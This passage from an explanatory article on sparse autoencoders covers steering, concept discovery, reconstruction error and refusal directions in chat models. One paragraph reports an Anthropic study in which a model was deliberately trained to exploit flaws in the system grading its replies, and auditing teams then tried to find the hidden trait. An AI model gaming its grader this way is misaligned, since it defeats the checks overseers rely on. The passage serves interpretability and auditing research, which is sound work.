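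They used layers 17 and 32 of the chat model, where Gemma Scope has only base-model SAEs, so a base SAE can evidently supply good steering directions. SAEs with only about 10 active latents per token also steered roughly as well as denser ones. This is some evidence against Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that low L0 causes the disappointing steering results, although picking the best matches could hide a difference.

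Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. They value it as a way to test whether a latent causes what its label describes. Adding a sentence to the system prompt is the obvious first attempt for someone who just wants a chat model to refuse more often.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Probes need labelled examples, and prompts need a description of the desired behaviour. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results all concern concepts that researchers specified in advance, and that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to specify. The question-mark latent is a small example, because Smith and colleagues weren't looking for it. They say they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only a linear probe.

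*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar success at finding such flaws with simpler methods that don't use SAEs, such as running a trained probe over a large body of text and reading the text it scores highest.

Audits of models with hidden traits are a more demanding test. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its replies, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline for this task. He took this mostly as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought.

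Semantic search needs the training data, which outsiders rarely have for a released chat model. An SAE needs only the weights, so it may still be useful to an outside auditor. But the auditor can also question the model directly, and one of Smith's co-authors thinks such black-box methods often give good enough explanations today.

Marks puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in discovery, and more in cases where no dataset can isolate the concept. For example, it may be hard to collect data that separates a model reporting what it believes from a model reporting what the user believes. An auditor who could recognize the relevant latents might turn one off without such data. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues removed gender-related latents from a classifier of people's professions without using gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned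 out to work too. That makes the experiment less impressive, but the argument still applies to concepts that no list of words can capture.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

No latent describes the reconstruction error e, so a list of active latents can be accurate and still omit something important. In the invented example with five latents, the error was (0.112, −0.084, 0), which is 0.14 times the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). That direction is perpendicular to both active latents. If the model used it to track whether the user is joking, the SAE would lose that information completely, even though the error is only 0.5% of the activation's squared length.

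Smith and colleagues measured a loss of this kind by training linear probes on reconstructions instead of the original activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on new kinds, where the share of pairs the probe got wrong rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat reduced the drop on new kinds only to 0.039.

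For a behaviour with a known direction, the missing share is easy to compute. Let r be the refusal direction, and let r_e be the same difference in means computed on the errors. Each activation is its reconstruction plus its error, so r = r̂ + r_e exactly, and the share of r that the latents leave out is

(r · r_e) ÷ ‖r‖².

If this comes to 0.4, the latents account for 60% of the refusal direction's squared length, however convincing their labels are.

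A large share in the error doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a concept. If the SAE has the right latent but underestimates its activation, the remainder along that latent's direction stays in the error. To test whether the error affects refusals, a researcher can keep the reconstruction on harmful requests but replace the error with its average over harmless ones. If refusals stop, they depended on something in the error.

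Reconstruction error also makes failed interventions harder to interpret. Subtracting a latent leaves the error in place, so if the model still refuses, the refusal may depend on another latent or on the part of the activation that the SAE didn't capture. If an audit finds no suspicious latents, the auditor has no known direction to test, but can still rank tokens by the size of the error relative to the activation's distance from the mean and read the conversations where this ratio is highest.
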